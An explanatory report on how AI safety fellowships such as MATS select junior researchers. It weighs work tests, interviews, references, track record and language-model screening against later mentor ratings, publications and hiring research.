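# Work tests versus track record in selecting junior AI safety research fellows

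## How fellowships choose applicants, and how a selection method can be checked

An AI safety research fellowship is a funded programme, lasting weeks or months, in which a junior researcher does a project under a mentor. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and the fellowships mainly serve people starting a career in it, such as students, recent graduates, and engineers or academics moving from other fields. MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, takes more than a hundred fellows in a typical cohort. ERA runs a smaller fellowship in Cambridge, England. Hundreds or thousands of people apply for a few dozen to about a hundred places, so the programmes reject most applicants.

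Selection usually starts with the steps that take the least effort. Applicants submit a form with a CV and some written answers, and reviewers screen out most of them. Those who remain may take a test and then an interview. Near the end, the programme contacts referees and makes its offers. Programmes skip or reorder steps, and they differ in who decides. At MATS, central staff narrow the field, and then each stream (a mentor or group of mentors) chooses its own fellows. ERA relies on written answers, interviews and references.

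By the end of selection, an organiser may have five kinds of evidence about an applicant. A work test is a paid or unpaid task that resembles the fellowship's work and that the programme sets and scores during selection. An interview is a live conversation, which psychologists call structured when every applicant for a role gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on the same scale. A reference is the opinion of someone who knows the applicant's work. Track record means what the applicant has done, such as papers, projects and research jobs. Credentials are degrees, institutions and job titles, as distinct from the work done there. A CV mixes the last two. For example, it may list a year at a famous laboratory, which is a credential, and a paper from that year, which is track record.

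Organisers who favour work tests argue that the tests widen access. A student at a university with no AI safety researchers probably has no paper in the field and no referee whom a mentor would recognise, but can still find the flaw in an experiment in an afternoon. The other kinds of evidence also have known biases. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) cites research that found gender bias in the wording of recommendation letters, and an experiment in which science faculty preferred CVs with men's names to comparable ones with women's. Small notes that even requiring research experience raises problems of access.

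The argument for track record is that research tends to go wrong slowly, so a test lasting a few hours cannot show whether an applicant will abandon a failing idea in week five or finish the write-up after the interesting part is over. A long project can show both if it is clear who did what. Work tests also take up evenings that applicants with jobs or children may not have.

### Predicting admission and predicting performance

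Both camps say their method is predictive, which can mean either that applicants with high scores were admitted or that they did better work afterwards. Psychologists call the second predictive validity. The first is almost guaranteed when the people making the decisions have seen the scores. If a fellowship admitted the applicants with the neatest handwriting, handwriting would predict admission perfectly but might have no bearing on the quality of their research. Even when interviewers have not seen an applicant's test score, a match between the score and their decision shows only that the two judgements agree, and both could be wrong for the same reason.

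The usual measure for graded outcomes, such as a mentor's rating out of ten, is the correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of variance explained, which is how much of the spread in people's performance goes along with the spread in their scores. A correlation of 0.5 therefore accounts for a quarter of the variance, which is a good result by the standards of selection research. Small takes the 0.5 figure from a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) that compared graduate students' scores on the subject tests of the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, with ratings by their professors.

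For yes-or-no outcomes, such as admitted or rejected, researchers often use the AUC, which is the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the scores separate the groups perfectly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, a random person from the better half of performers outscores a random person from the worse half about 73% of the time, an AUC of 0.73.

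### What selection does to a correlation

A fellowship can check its test against later work only for the people it admitted. If it admitted them partly on the test, their scores lie close together, which shrinks the correlation between scores and performance. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose a score correlates 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the programme admits the top 10% by that score alone. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), tabulate how far such a cut narrows the scores: if the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 1 among applicants, it is 0.41 among those admitted. Variance is the square of that, about 0.17. The score used to account for 0.25 of the variance in performance, and now accounts for 0.25 × 0.17, or about 0.04. The 0.75 that came from everything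 else is untouched. The score's share is now 0.04 out of 0.79, roughly 5%, and the square root of that share is the new correlation. In one line, with *u* for the narrowed spread:

$$r_{\text{admitted}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1+(u^2-1)\,r^2}} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.41}{\sqrt{1+(0.41^2-1)\times 0.25}} \approx 0.23$$

The test is as good as it was before, but a programme with 70 fellows would detect a correlation of 0.23 only about half the time at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 145 fellows to detect it four times in five.

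Real programmes weigh several things at once, which can distort the picture further. A fellow admitted despite a poor test score probably had another strength, such as a strong paper or an enthusiastic referee, and one admitted with a thin CV probably did very well on the test. Strengths that were unrelated among applicants therefore tend to look negatively correlated among those admitted. Small simulated this with 100,000 students whose performance depended equally on test score and research experience, which were unrelated to each other, plus a large element of chance. The simulated committee admitted 23% of the students. When it added the two measures together, giving the test twice the weight of experience, test scores had no significant correlation with performance among the admitted students as a whole. In the lower half of the admitted group, the correlation was clearly negative because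 the committee had admitted high scorers with little experience.

The correlation inside a cohort therefore depends on how the programme used the score. If the committee relies heavily on a good test, the test looks useless, while a trait it neglected tends to look strongly predictive. Small treats a strong correlation among admitted students as a possible sign that the trait got too little weight. Small recommends sampling as widely as possible, measuring more than one trait, and comparing the spread among those admitted with the spread among all applicants. Any fellowship that keeps its application scores can make that comparison.

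### What research on hiring has found

Psychologists who study ordinary jobs have far more data. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) was the standard summary for two decades. It used 85 years of research to estimate how well 19 methods predict job performance, usually measured by supervisor ratings. Sackett and colleagues revised many of the figures in 2022. The table gives both sets of estimates as correlations with performance.

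| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample (a work test) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Past achievements, scored against a scale | 0.45 | none |
| Trial period in the job | 0.44 | none |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Reference check | 0.26 | none |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Points for credentials | 0.11 | none |
| Years of education | 0.10 | none |

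(Handwriting analysis came in at 0.02.)

Much of the revision concerns range restriction. Earlier researchers had raised their correlations, often by about 40%, to correct for a narrowing of scores that they estimated from studies of job applicants. But most of the studies they pooled had tested current employees who were hired on some other basis, and in those studies the narrowing is slight. Sackett and colleagues therefore removed the correction wherever they saw no sound basis for it. Some researchers dispute this, though even under the most extreme assumptions the team thought plausible, the revised estimates rise by no more than 0.04. The estimate for work samples fell instead because the team used a newer meta-analysis of 54 studies, 53 of them of current employees. When a fellowship checks a test on fellows it chose by that test, however, the narrowing is severe.

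Structured interviews now rank highest, but their results vary widely between employers. In a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the plausible range for a structured interview's correlation with job performance at 0.18 to 0.66. The low end for work samples is 0.21, so a cautious employer has little reason to prefer the interview. The same paper complicates the argument that work tests widen access, because the average gap between Black and White Americans is 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 on structured interviews.

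For track record, the most informative comparison in the table is between scoring achievements and counting credentials. The method with a validity of 0.45 asks applicants to describe what they have accomplished and scores the answers against worked examples, while the method with a validity of 0.11 awards fixed points for years of schooling, years of experience and courses completed. Schmidt and Hunter attribute the gap to the points method not measuring how well applicants did. The comparison does not strongly support reading an applicant's papers over counting degrees, because the 0.45 comes from five studies in a 1979 technical report that Sackett and colleagues could not obtain. They declined to rely on it, or on the figure for trial periods, which comes from a report on the petroleum industry.

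There are several reasons to doubt that any of these numbers apply to junior research. Schmidt and Hunter say their conclusions apply mainly to jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual and clerical work. They also say that work samples suit only applicants who already know the job, and Sackett and colleagues give the same warning about jobs where people learn the skills after they start. A fellowship is partly training, so a work test may select applicants who already have the skills the fellowship is meant to teach. The figure for references predates the lawsuits that made American employers wary of giving candid ones, and academic referees differ from employers anyway. The 0.10 for education describes differences among people applying for the same job, for instance between nine and twelve years of school, so it is weak evidence about the value of a doctorate.

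Fellowships accept a smaller share of applicants than employers typically do, which makes testing more useful. Schmidt and Hunter describe employers as typically hiring 30% to 70% of applicants. They calculate the gain from a selection method by multiplying its validity by the spread in performance and by how far the average chosen applicant's score is above the average applicant's. At a validity of 0.33, hiring the top half by score yields people who perform about 0.26 standard deviations above the average applicant, and hiring the top tenth yields 0.58. With so many applicants per place, even a mediocre predictor is fairly useful to a fellowship, if it predicts performance there at all.

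### Measures of success and the missing study

To check a selection method, a programme needs some measure of how its fellows turned out, and each obvious measure has a flaw. Mentor ratings arrive soonest and concern the work itself, but they are noisy. Sackett and colleagues cite research in which the agreement between two supervisors rating the same worker was about 0.60 for simple jobs and 0.48 for complex ones. Mentors at MATS also rate fellows they picked themselves. Publications come later and depend heavily on the project and the mentor. Jobs come later still, and employers read CVs too, so credentials could predict who gets hired even if they don't predict who does good research.

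An average may also miss what organisers care about most. One organiser who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, expects the best three people in a group of fifteen to often have more impact than the other twelve combined. Those three are hard to identify in advance. Between a senior researcher's early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later ratings of the same people, the average barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

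In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside the field reviewed 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS and ERA, and complained that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. The specialist questioned whether the programmes do any good, since people keen enough to win a place might have entered the field anyway. The specialist proposed comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it, since the two groups should be similar, and pooling several programmes because single cohorts are too small.

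MATS replied in the comments that its main aim is to get strong people into safety careers faster, and that it deliberately picks the strongest it can find. It was unenthusiastic about a trial that would admit people at random. It said that its mentors are volunteers who will not work with fellows they did not want, and that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, a long time if advanced AI is only a few years away. It added that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, had investigated its impact in detail without publishing the results. The reply is a reasonably good argument against a randomised trial but a weaker one against the original proposal, as the specialist pointed out, because comparing people on either side of a past cutoff changes nobody's admission and needs only old scores and public career records.

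The same follow-up of rejected applicants would also help check the selection method. Rejected applicants have the low scores that are missing from a cohort, so tracking their later papers and jobs would allow a programme to compare scores with outcomes over a wider range of scores. However, the fellowship itself may have improved the outcomes of those who got in. Mentor ratings can't be used for this comparison because mentors don't supervise rejected applicants.

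## MATS's central screening compared with mentors' later ratings

MATS (originally SERI MATS) left selection to its mentors for most of its history. For the fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, mentors set their own questions and tasks. That cohort had 429 applicants and 63 participants, and mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

That winter MATS also hired CodeSignal, a company that runs programming tests, to screen applicants to streams doing experimental machine-learning research. It could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to choose who took one. In its retrospective on the cohort, MATS said it planned to test all applicants to mentors who needed engineering skill, because it regarded mentors' time as the scarcest resource. Mentors who no longer had to check programming ability could assess the applicants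 who passed more closely.

Streams still chose their own fellows in cohorts 7 and 8. MATS added some central review in cohort 9 and made it the main filter in cohort 10, the cohort of summer 2026. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied that time. A large language model (LLM) removed about a tenth of them at the first stage and then graded the materials of the rest. For the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the grades into one composite score:

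$$\text{composite} = 0.50 \times \text{research skills} + 0.35 \times \text{technical execution} + 0.15 \times \text{soft skills}$$

MATS multiplied the research grade by 0.85 for experience in a field adjacent to the stream's, and by 0.60 for experience in a distant one. It chose the weights by judgement, as its *Are the composite weights right?* acknowledges. The composite therefore mostly measures track record, as assessed by a language model. In all, 804 applicants reached the streams, which ranked 189 of them, and MATS made 126 offers.

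### The May 2026 analysis

MATS (2026) reviewed this process in 31 analyses of cohorts 6 to 10, generated on 10 May 2026. No author's name appears on the site. The analyses use internal application records and mentor ratings, and they mention a "Sanyu" who re-ran part of the scoring. Sanyu Rajakumar runs the application process, according to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar* page. The analyses also cite CLAUDE.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI model probably did some of the analysis and writing for someone at MATS.

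The prose needs checking against the tables. For example, the text of MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but in the table that share falls from 44% in cohort 6 to 35% in cohort 10.

A larger gap is that there are no mentor ratings for the summer 2026 fellows, the only cohort that MATS screened centrally throughout, because they had not started work. MATS could instead check whether the composite score predicted which applicants the streams would rank. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 across the whole empirical track, which is that high mostly because people below the cutoff hardly ever reached a stream. Among those who did reach one, the AUC is 0.68, which indicates moderate agreement between a language model's scores and the mentors' judgements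 of who looked promising. The programme ended in August, so MATS should by now be able to find out whether the high scorers did better research.

### The coding test

MATS noticed in cohort 8 that CodeSignal scores predicted who got in but not how well those fellows did. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports the same result for cohorts 7 and 9, which took the same test. The last four columns of the table describe the fellows whose mentors rated them. The correlations are rank correlations, which compare the order of fellows on each measure.

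| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with overall rating | With research execution | With mission alignment | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.29 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.33 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.14 | 71 |

Across the three cohorts combined, the scores' correlation with the overall rating is about −0.09 (95% interval roughly −0.23 to +0.05). The admission figures are less informative because reviewers probably looked at the scores. MATS also entered a zero for anyone it caught cheating, which raises the AUC if reviewers rejected them.

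Range restriction alone can't explain the missing correlation. Mentors admitted about a tenth of the people who took the test. If scores follow a bell curve, AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 then imply that the spread of scores among fellows was still around 90% of the spread among applicants. That would reduce a true correlation of 0.33, the revised estimate for work samples in ordinary jobs, only to about 0.30. (The test has a maximum score of 600, and a crowd of applicants at the maximum would make the narrowing somewhat worse.)

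Compensating strengths could explain more. Suppose mentors admit the top tenth of applicants on an overall impression, which correlates 0.44 with the coding score, about what the AUCs imply, and 0.5 with later performance. Choosing the top tenth removes 83% of the variance in that impression. If coding scores correlate 0.2 with performance among all applicants, the correlation among fellows is

$$\frac{0.2 - 0.83 \times 0.44 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.83 \times 0.44^2)(1 - 0.83 \times 0.5^2)}} \approx 0.02$$

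So a weakly useful test could look useless, but this is less likely for a good one. For a true correlation of 0.33 to appear as 0.05, the top of the interval, the mentors' overall impression would have to correlate about 0.8 with performance, well above any selection method studied in ordinary jobs.

Compensating strengths also seem to explain the mission alignment ratings. Coding scores correlated negatively with these ratings in every cohort, averaging about −0.25, which is unlikely to be chance, although MATS calls the correlations with individual ratings small and inconsistent. Perhaps mentors took some excellent programmers who cared less about AI safety, and some weaker programmers who cared a great deal. That would lower the correlation with the overall rating, which averages four scores including mission alignment. But coding scores didn't predict research execution either, where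 programming ability ought to matter most.

One result from summer 2026 favours the test. MATS sent 14 applicants through to the streams because their coding scores were in the top tenth, although they had not advanced on the composite. Streams ranked five of these applicants, but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the normal way. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* treats this difference as clear evidence of value.

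The comparison is uneven, however, because the two groups had very different composite scores. The 14 programmers averaged 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, slightly above the average for everyone on the track who reached a stream, while the other 14 averaged 0.06. Streams ranked 19% of all the empirical applicants who reached them, and the five programmers they ranked, out of 14, are too few to show that the programmers did better than that. The applicants also took a different version of the test, and the outcome is again the streams' opinion at selection.

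The analysis recommends dropping CodeSignal or giving it less weight, which seems right for choosing among applicants who can already program. That doesn't mean mentors should take people who can't program, and the test may still save mentors time, which was the original reason for using it.

For autumn 2026 MATS kept a coding test but changed its content. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by a fellow in that cohort, describes the new test as 90 minutes of writing evaluations for the output of language models. The fellow scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range, and still got an offer. The fellow's CV had three papers in mathematics and automated planning but no machine-learning experience, and the fellow credited the interview mainly to an essay for the stream. The whole application took 35 to 40 hours, including about four on the central tests and 20 to 25 on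 the streams' written questions.

### Human reviewers, papers and counts of skills

MATS also had human reviewers grade each applicant to cohorts 8 and 9 on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. Together, the four grades explained 16% of the variance in mentor ratings in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*.

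Any set of predictors explains some variance by chance when the sample is small. The standard correction for this lowers both figures to about 12%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. That is a good result among people mentors had already selected, and it makes human review the best-supported method in the MATS data.

In the same analysis, MATS tested part of the automated approach. A language model sorted the skills in each older application into three tiers, from familiar to expert, and MATS counted the items in each tier. The counts explained about 5% of the variance in cohort 8 and 6% in cohort 9, or roughly 1% after the same correction. The gap resembles the one Schmidt and Hunter reported between scoring achievements and counting credentials.

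MATS reasonably warns that the comparison is unfair to the new process, which grades the skills in a way that nobody has done for the older cohorts. But by summer 2026, MATS was using a language model's grades to decide who reached a mentor, before it had checked those grades against anyone's performance.

It is less clear how much of the human reviewers' success came from reading track records, since one of their four grades was for motivation. The overview names the publication record as the most consistent signal. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which contains MATS's detailed regressions, instead singles out research independence as looking meaningful in both cohorts, and concludes that no feature was a strong predictor throughout.

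There is better evidence that the publication-record grade predicts later papers. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, it contributed more than any other feature to the models for cohorts 8 and 9. Using all the features, the models predicted whether a fellow later published, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 across cohorts 6 to 9. Those figures overstate how well the features predict publication, because MATS fitted and tested each model on the same people, and cohort 8 had only 21 fellows for as many as nine predictors. The cohorts also had very different amounts of time to publish. In cohort 6, 26 of 42 fellows had published after about two years, compared with 12 of 87 in cohort 9 after about six months. The cohort 9 model may therefore partly have identified fellows who publish quickly.

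### Degrees and referees

The regressions on mentor ratings included each fellow's highest level of education. Like the other variables, education didn't strongly predict ratings in every cohort, though a modest advantage for people with doctorates could easily go undetected in samples of 55 to 67 fellows. The regressions also can't settle the argument about credentials in general, because MATS didn't include the prestige of a fellow's university or former employer.

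MATS analysed who applicants' referees were, but not what they wrote. In summer 2026, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not, the largest gap for any type of referee in MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. The references themselves may have contributed to this gap, since reviewers could read them and a mentor may trust a colleague's word. But people with such referees have usually worked in the field already, so their experience may explain the gap as much as the references do.

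MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares referee types with mentor ratings for 86 fellows in cohort 9, the only cohort with data on both. Mentors rated the 32 fellows with a referee from a safety organisation 0.33 points higher on average than the others, on a ten-point scale, but chance alone could produce that difference in groups this small. Referee type also didn't improve the prediction once the model included the human reviewers' grades, perhaps because the reviewers had already credited the same experience when grading motivation.

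Mentors rated fellows with a referee from academic machine learning 0.49 points lower than other fellows. In summer 2026, however, the streams ranked a larger share of applicants with such a referee (11.3%) than of those without one (7.1%).

Compensating strengths may again explain the difference. People with strong academic backgrounds may have won places despite knowing less about AI safety, which is one of the things mentors rate. However, the difference is only just larger than chance would usually produce, and it is the most striking of seven differences that MATS calculated from more than a handful of fellows.

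### How good the mentor ratings are

All the application features together explained 8% of the variance in mentor ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. MATS summarises this as under 25%, but the figures in its own table are higher for cohorts 8 and 9. After correcting for the number of predictors, the features explained roughly none of the variance in cohort 7, a quarter in cohort 8 and an eighth in cohort 9.

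MATS concludes that selecting from applications is fundamentally noisy, but some of the noise comes from the mentors' ratings. When two supervisors rate the same worker in a complex job, their ratings correlate at 0.48. If two mentors would agree about a fellow only that well, no selection method could explain more than about 48% of the variance in ratings. Explaining a quarter of it would be respectable, since that is about half the maximum.

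Mentors give separate scores for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good opinion of someone in one area raises their scores in the others, though some fellows may be good at several things. Either way, the scores are poorly suited to showing which test predicts which skill.

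Fellows also write a research plan during the programme, which reviewers grade. The grades correlated with mentor ratings at +0.23 in cohort 7, +0.11 in cohort 8 and +0.06 in cohort 9, and hardly at all with later publication, according to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*. MATS trusts the mentors more, which is reasonable because they follow the work for weeks, but we can't tell from the low correlations alone which of the two measures is flawed.

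Comparing cohorts is harder still. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for cohorts 6 through 9. Cohort 9 was the first with some central review, and the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% in cohort 8 to 40% in cohort 9. MATS sees no clear improvement in selection, and its caution is sensible because the mentors and applicants changed too.

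One critic has argued online that the typical fellow has become less useful to AI safety while ratings have held up, because more mentors now want mainly machine-learning skill. A member of the MATS team agreed that more mentors now care mainly about research execution, and considered this a good thing. If mentors' priorities have shifted this way, their ratings are a fair test of whether a selection method finds people who can carry out a mentor's project, but a poorer test of whether it finds people who will later choose good projects of their own.

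## Longer work tasks at MATS, paid and unpaid

Some MATS mentors ask for far more than a 90-minute test. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), runs a stream with its own admissions process. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the summer 2024 round, includes a comment from Nanda that admission is "heavily based on a work task" and involves no interviews.

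In the August 2025 call for applications, Nanda asked people to pick an interpretability problem, work on it for about 12 hours and at most 20, and send in a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary, and background reading didn't count towards the limit. Nanda wanted to learn something new from each application, so applicants had to clearly explain a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. They could submit research they had already done, but Nanda held it to a higher standard.

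About 32 people then join a paid, five-week online phase. The first three weeks are part-time, with reading, talks and small projects. In the last two, participants work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. The eight or so with the best sprint projects go on to 12 weeks in person, where each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) describes the same structure for the next round. Applications closed on 23 December, the online phase began in February and the 12 weeks began in June.

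Nanda sets such a long task mainly to find promising people who don't look good on paper. In cohort 8, five of the eight fellows had little interpretability experience. The 33 fellows in the four cohorts before the August 2025 call included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders, and nine people with a recent or unfinished doctorate in machine learning. Almost all of the 33 published a conference paper as joint first author.

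The process admits people with little track record, and they do well. The task's contribution is harder to judge because they all also had Nanda's supervision and there is no comparison group. Nanda says that assessing applicants is still very noisy.

### What a paid trial adds

The sprint is a trial, in which the mentor watches people do something close to the job itself. It also lasts much longer than the first task, which makes it less vulnerable to luck. Suppose that two separate 12-hour tasks by the same person would produce scores that correlate at 0.4 (an invented figure). Two full-time weeks are about 80 hours, or 6.7 times as long. The standard formula for lengthening a test then gives

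$$\frac{6.7 \times 0.4}{1 + 5.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.82$$

The formula overestimates the value of a sprint because it treats the extra hours as additional separate tasks. A pair that picks a bad problem on the first day may lose the whole two weeks.

A trial can also show how people learn. Unlike an ordinary work test, it gives newcomers time to catch up, in this case three weeks of preparation. But when people work in pairs, it is hard to tell who deserves credit for the project.

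With two steps, Nanda could also check the first one fairly well by comparing the 32 participants' application scores with their sprint results, including those of the 24 who go no further. Range restriction would still weaken the correlation, but less than it does among the eight fellows.

The trial is expensive. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the winter 2026 cohort promised $4,800 to people turned down after the online phase, although another answer on the same page gave the amount for the five weeks as $4,200. Paying 32 people would cost $134,000 to $154,000, or $17,000 to $19,000 for each of the eight fellows chosen.

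Some of that money buys training. In cohort 8, five people who did only the online phase found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. The median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. But even a paid trial excludes people who can't get two weeks off work, and most of the events are in the British evening, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia.

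### Trainees whom the central screening rejected

In summer 2026, 23 of Nanda's trainees were also in MATS's general applicant pool, and the central screening rejected 14 of them. Streams still ranked eight of those 14 (57%), and five of the nine who had passed (56%). Passing the screening made no visible difference to a trainee's chance of being ranked, although the numbers are very small.

MATS concludes that the composite score correctly identified the 14 as below the bar. That is circular, since the bar is a composite score. The figures are also inconsistent, because the analysis gives the average score of the 14 as 2.12, which is above the cutoff of 0.00.

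The result doesn't show that Nanda's method works. The eight must have been ranked through a route outside the central screening, and MATS says only that this route could be Nanda's own. If so, Nanda was ranking people after already picking them once and watching them for five weeks. The ranking doesn't measure whether they went on to do good research.

Streams ranked 13 of the 23 applicants, but Nanda planned to take about eight, so either Nanda kept a waiting list or another mentor was interested in some of them. That mentor could be Arthur Conmy, who works for Nanda at DeepMind and runs a separate stream. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, Conmy offers to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take. Conmy would be giving a second opinion, but hardly an independent one. So the two methods gave different results for these applicants, and only their later work could show which result was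 right.

### The research-taste test

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems and sensible next steps. In summer 2026, MATS tried to measure it with a written exercise about a fictional research project, and streams could choose whether to require the exercise. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, written by a fellow, describes a test of the same kind for autumn 2026. It took about an hour and a half and mostly involved coming up with hypotheses and deciding which to follow up first. The fellow thought it rewarded people who reasoned well without becoming overconfident.

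MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the summer version.

| Grade | Takers | Ranked by a stream | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% | 64.4 |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% | 53.2 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% | 45.9 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% | 34.6 |
| Marked as cheating | 24 | 12% | 64.2 |

The test score had an AUC of 0.63 for predicting who would be ranked, about the same as the composite's 0.62 for the same people. But the correlation between the two scores was only 0.03, so the test seems to measure something that the application materials don't.

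MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that using both scores raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, and plays this down because the 95% interval for the gain just includes zero. But it is about the gain we should expect from a second test of this strength. If scores follow a bell curve, the AUCs imply that ranked applicants beat the rest by 0.48 standard deviations on the taste test and 0.45 on the composite. For unrelated scores, the combined gap is

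$$\sqrt{0.48^2 + 0.45^2} \approx 0.66$$

which corresponds to an AUC of 0.68. The first half of the test also did as well on its own as the whole, so MATS sensibly suggests dropping the second half.

These results all concern whom the mentors wanted. MATS says the streams "looked past" the high scores of people marked as cheating, which suggests that mentors could see the results. If so, part of the AUC may reflect only that mentors took the scores into account. The coding test also predicted admission but did not predict mentors' later ratings, and the same could prove true of the taste test.

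### The Megastream take-home

Megastream is a group of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations who share one application. In summer 2026 they reviewed all the empirical applicants who had reached the streams and sent roughly 80 to 112 of them a five-hour take-home research-engineering task. Anthropic and OpenAI ran the process, and the task was independent of MATS's scoring.

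MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports results for 87 people who completed the external work test. Their scores had a correlation of 0.05 with MATS's composite, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.26. CodeSignal scores correlated slightly more strongly with the work test, at 0.15, which is also compatible with no relation.

MATS calls this its cleanest external check but warns about range restriction, since all 87 had already passed several rounds. If composite scores among the 87 were 60% as spread out as among all applicants (a guess), the top of the interval would correspond to a correlation of about 0.41 in the full pool, but the central estimate would still be only 0.08. The take-home score is also a selection measure, so a low correlation could mean that either the composite or the take-home is a poor measure.

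Megastream evidently took the task seriously. The six people who got offers averaged 31.8 points, against 22.2 for the 80 rejected after the task. The 87 applicants who did the task spent about 435 hours on it in total. That is about 72 hours per offer, or nearly two working weeks, not counting the rest of their applications.

### Who should pay for the hours

An applicant to MATS's winter 2026 cohort published a breakdown of the 22 hours the application took: four on the general form, 13 on questions from individual streams, two on the coding test and three on a research proposal. The proposal was for a mentor the applicant hadn't applied to, and it didn't lead to an offer. The applicant spent about 60 hours applying to seven programmes and ended up at Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley that set a five-hour research assessment and about seven hours of other tests.

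Tests took up only five of the 22 hours, and an even smaller share of the autumn 2026 fellow's time. The summer 2024 applicant tracked 31 hours, more than half of them on interviews and preparing for them. A programme that paid for tests alone would leave most of the work unpaid. (MATS's own estimate for the general form, in *Applying to MATS*, was one to two hours.)

People were arguing about whether to pay applicants for work tasks before these programmes adopted their current methods. In *EA-jobs interviews are used by organizations/companies as free labor*, a doctoral student in history complained about spending hours on unpaid tasks for employers in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety. The student had never received feedback and suspected the employers of using the work, but had no evidence that they did.

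Several organisers replied that they do pay for work tests. One from the think tank Rethink Priorities said it relies heavily on the tests because they correlate best with job performance, and pays everyone who takes one. The Centre for Effective Altruism offers to pay for its longer tasks, except where visa rules forbid it. The head of Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate, pays finalists and gives feedback to everyone who does a test. All three thought tests were among their best predictors, but none gave figures.

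Paying for work tests can also hurt some applicants because, as one organiser in the discussion pointed out, an employer that doesn't pay can afford to invite more people. Another commenter worried about applicants with ordinary CVs who would have done very well if invited. This is probably the hardest part of the dispute, because work tests are supposed to help these people. If a programme has to cut its list to afford the test, it will probably cut by track record.

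The same commenter suggested that a very short first task could help. GovAI, a London research organisation that works on AI policy, does something similar. According to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, some applicants to the fellowship take a 20-minute reasoning test after the written application, and those who advance do a paid work test.

MATS has a 20-minute reasoning test for winter 2027, followed on the empirical track by a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. MATS doesn't mention payment for either test. Shortlisted applicants to the MATS Residency, a separate programme for longer research, get either an interview or a paid work test.

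MATS could afford to pay for some of its longer tasks. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the current stipend as $1,600 for a 40-hour week, or $40 an hour. At that rate, the Megastream take-home would have cost $17,400, or $2,900 per offer, compared with the $43,200 MATS now spends on each fellow's stipend and computing alone. Paying for Nanda's first task would cost at least $48,000 per hundred applicants, for a stream that takes eight people, so Nanda would have to screen applicants another way first.

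The best evidence on whether payment changes who applies comes from a distant setting. Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina (2021), in *The Selection of Talent*, found that an employer in Ethiopia attracted more talented applicants by offering a small payment for applying. They estimate that applying was expensive for jobseekers, especially the more able ones. A second experiment showed that local recruiters underestimated the effect of the payment. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty policies, the trial involved 4,689 jobseekers and a clerical job in Addis Ababa, and a higher wage improved the applicant pool by a similar amount.

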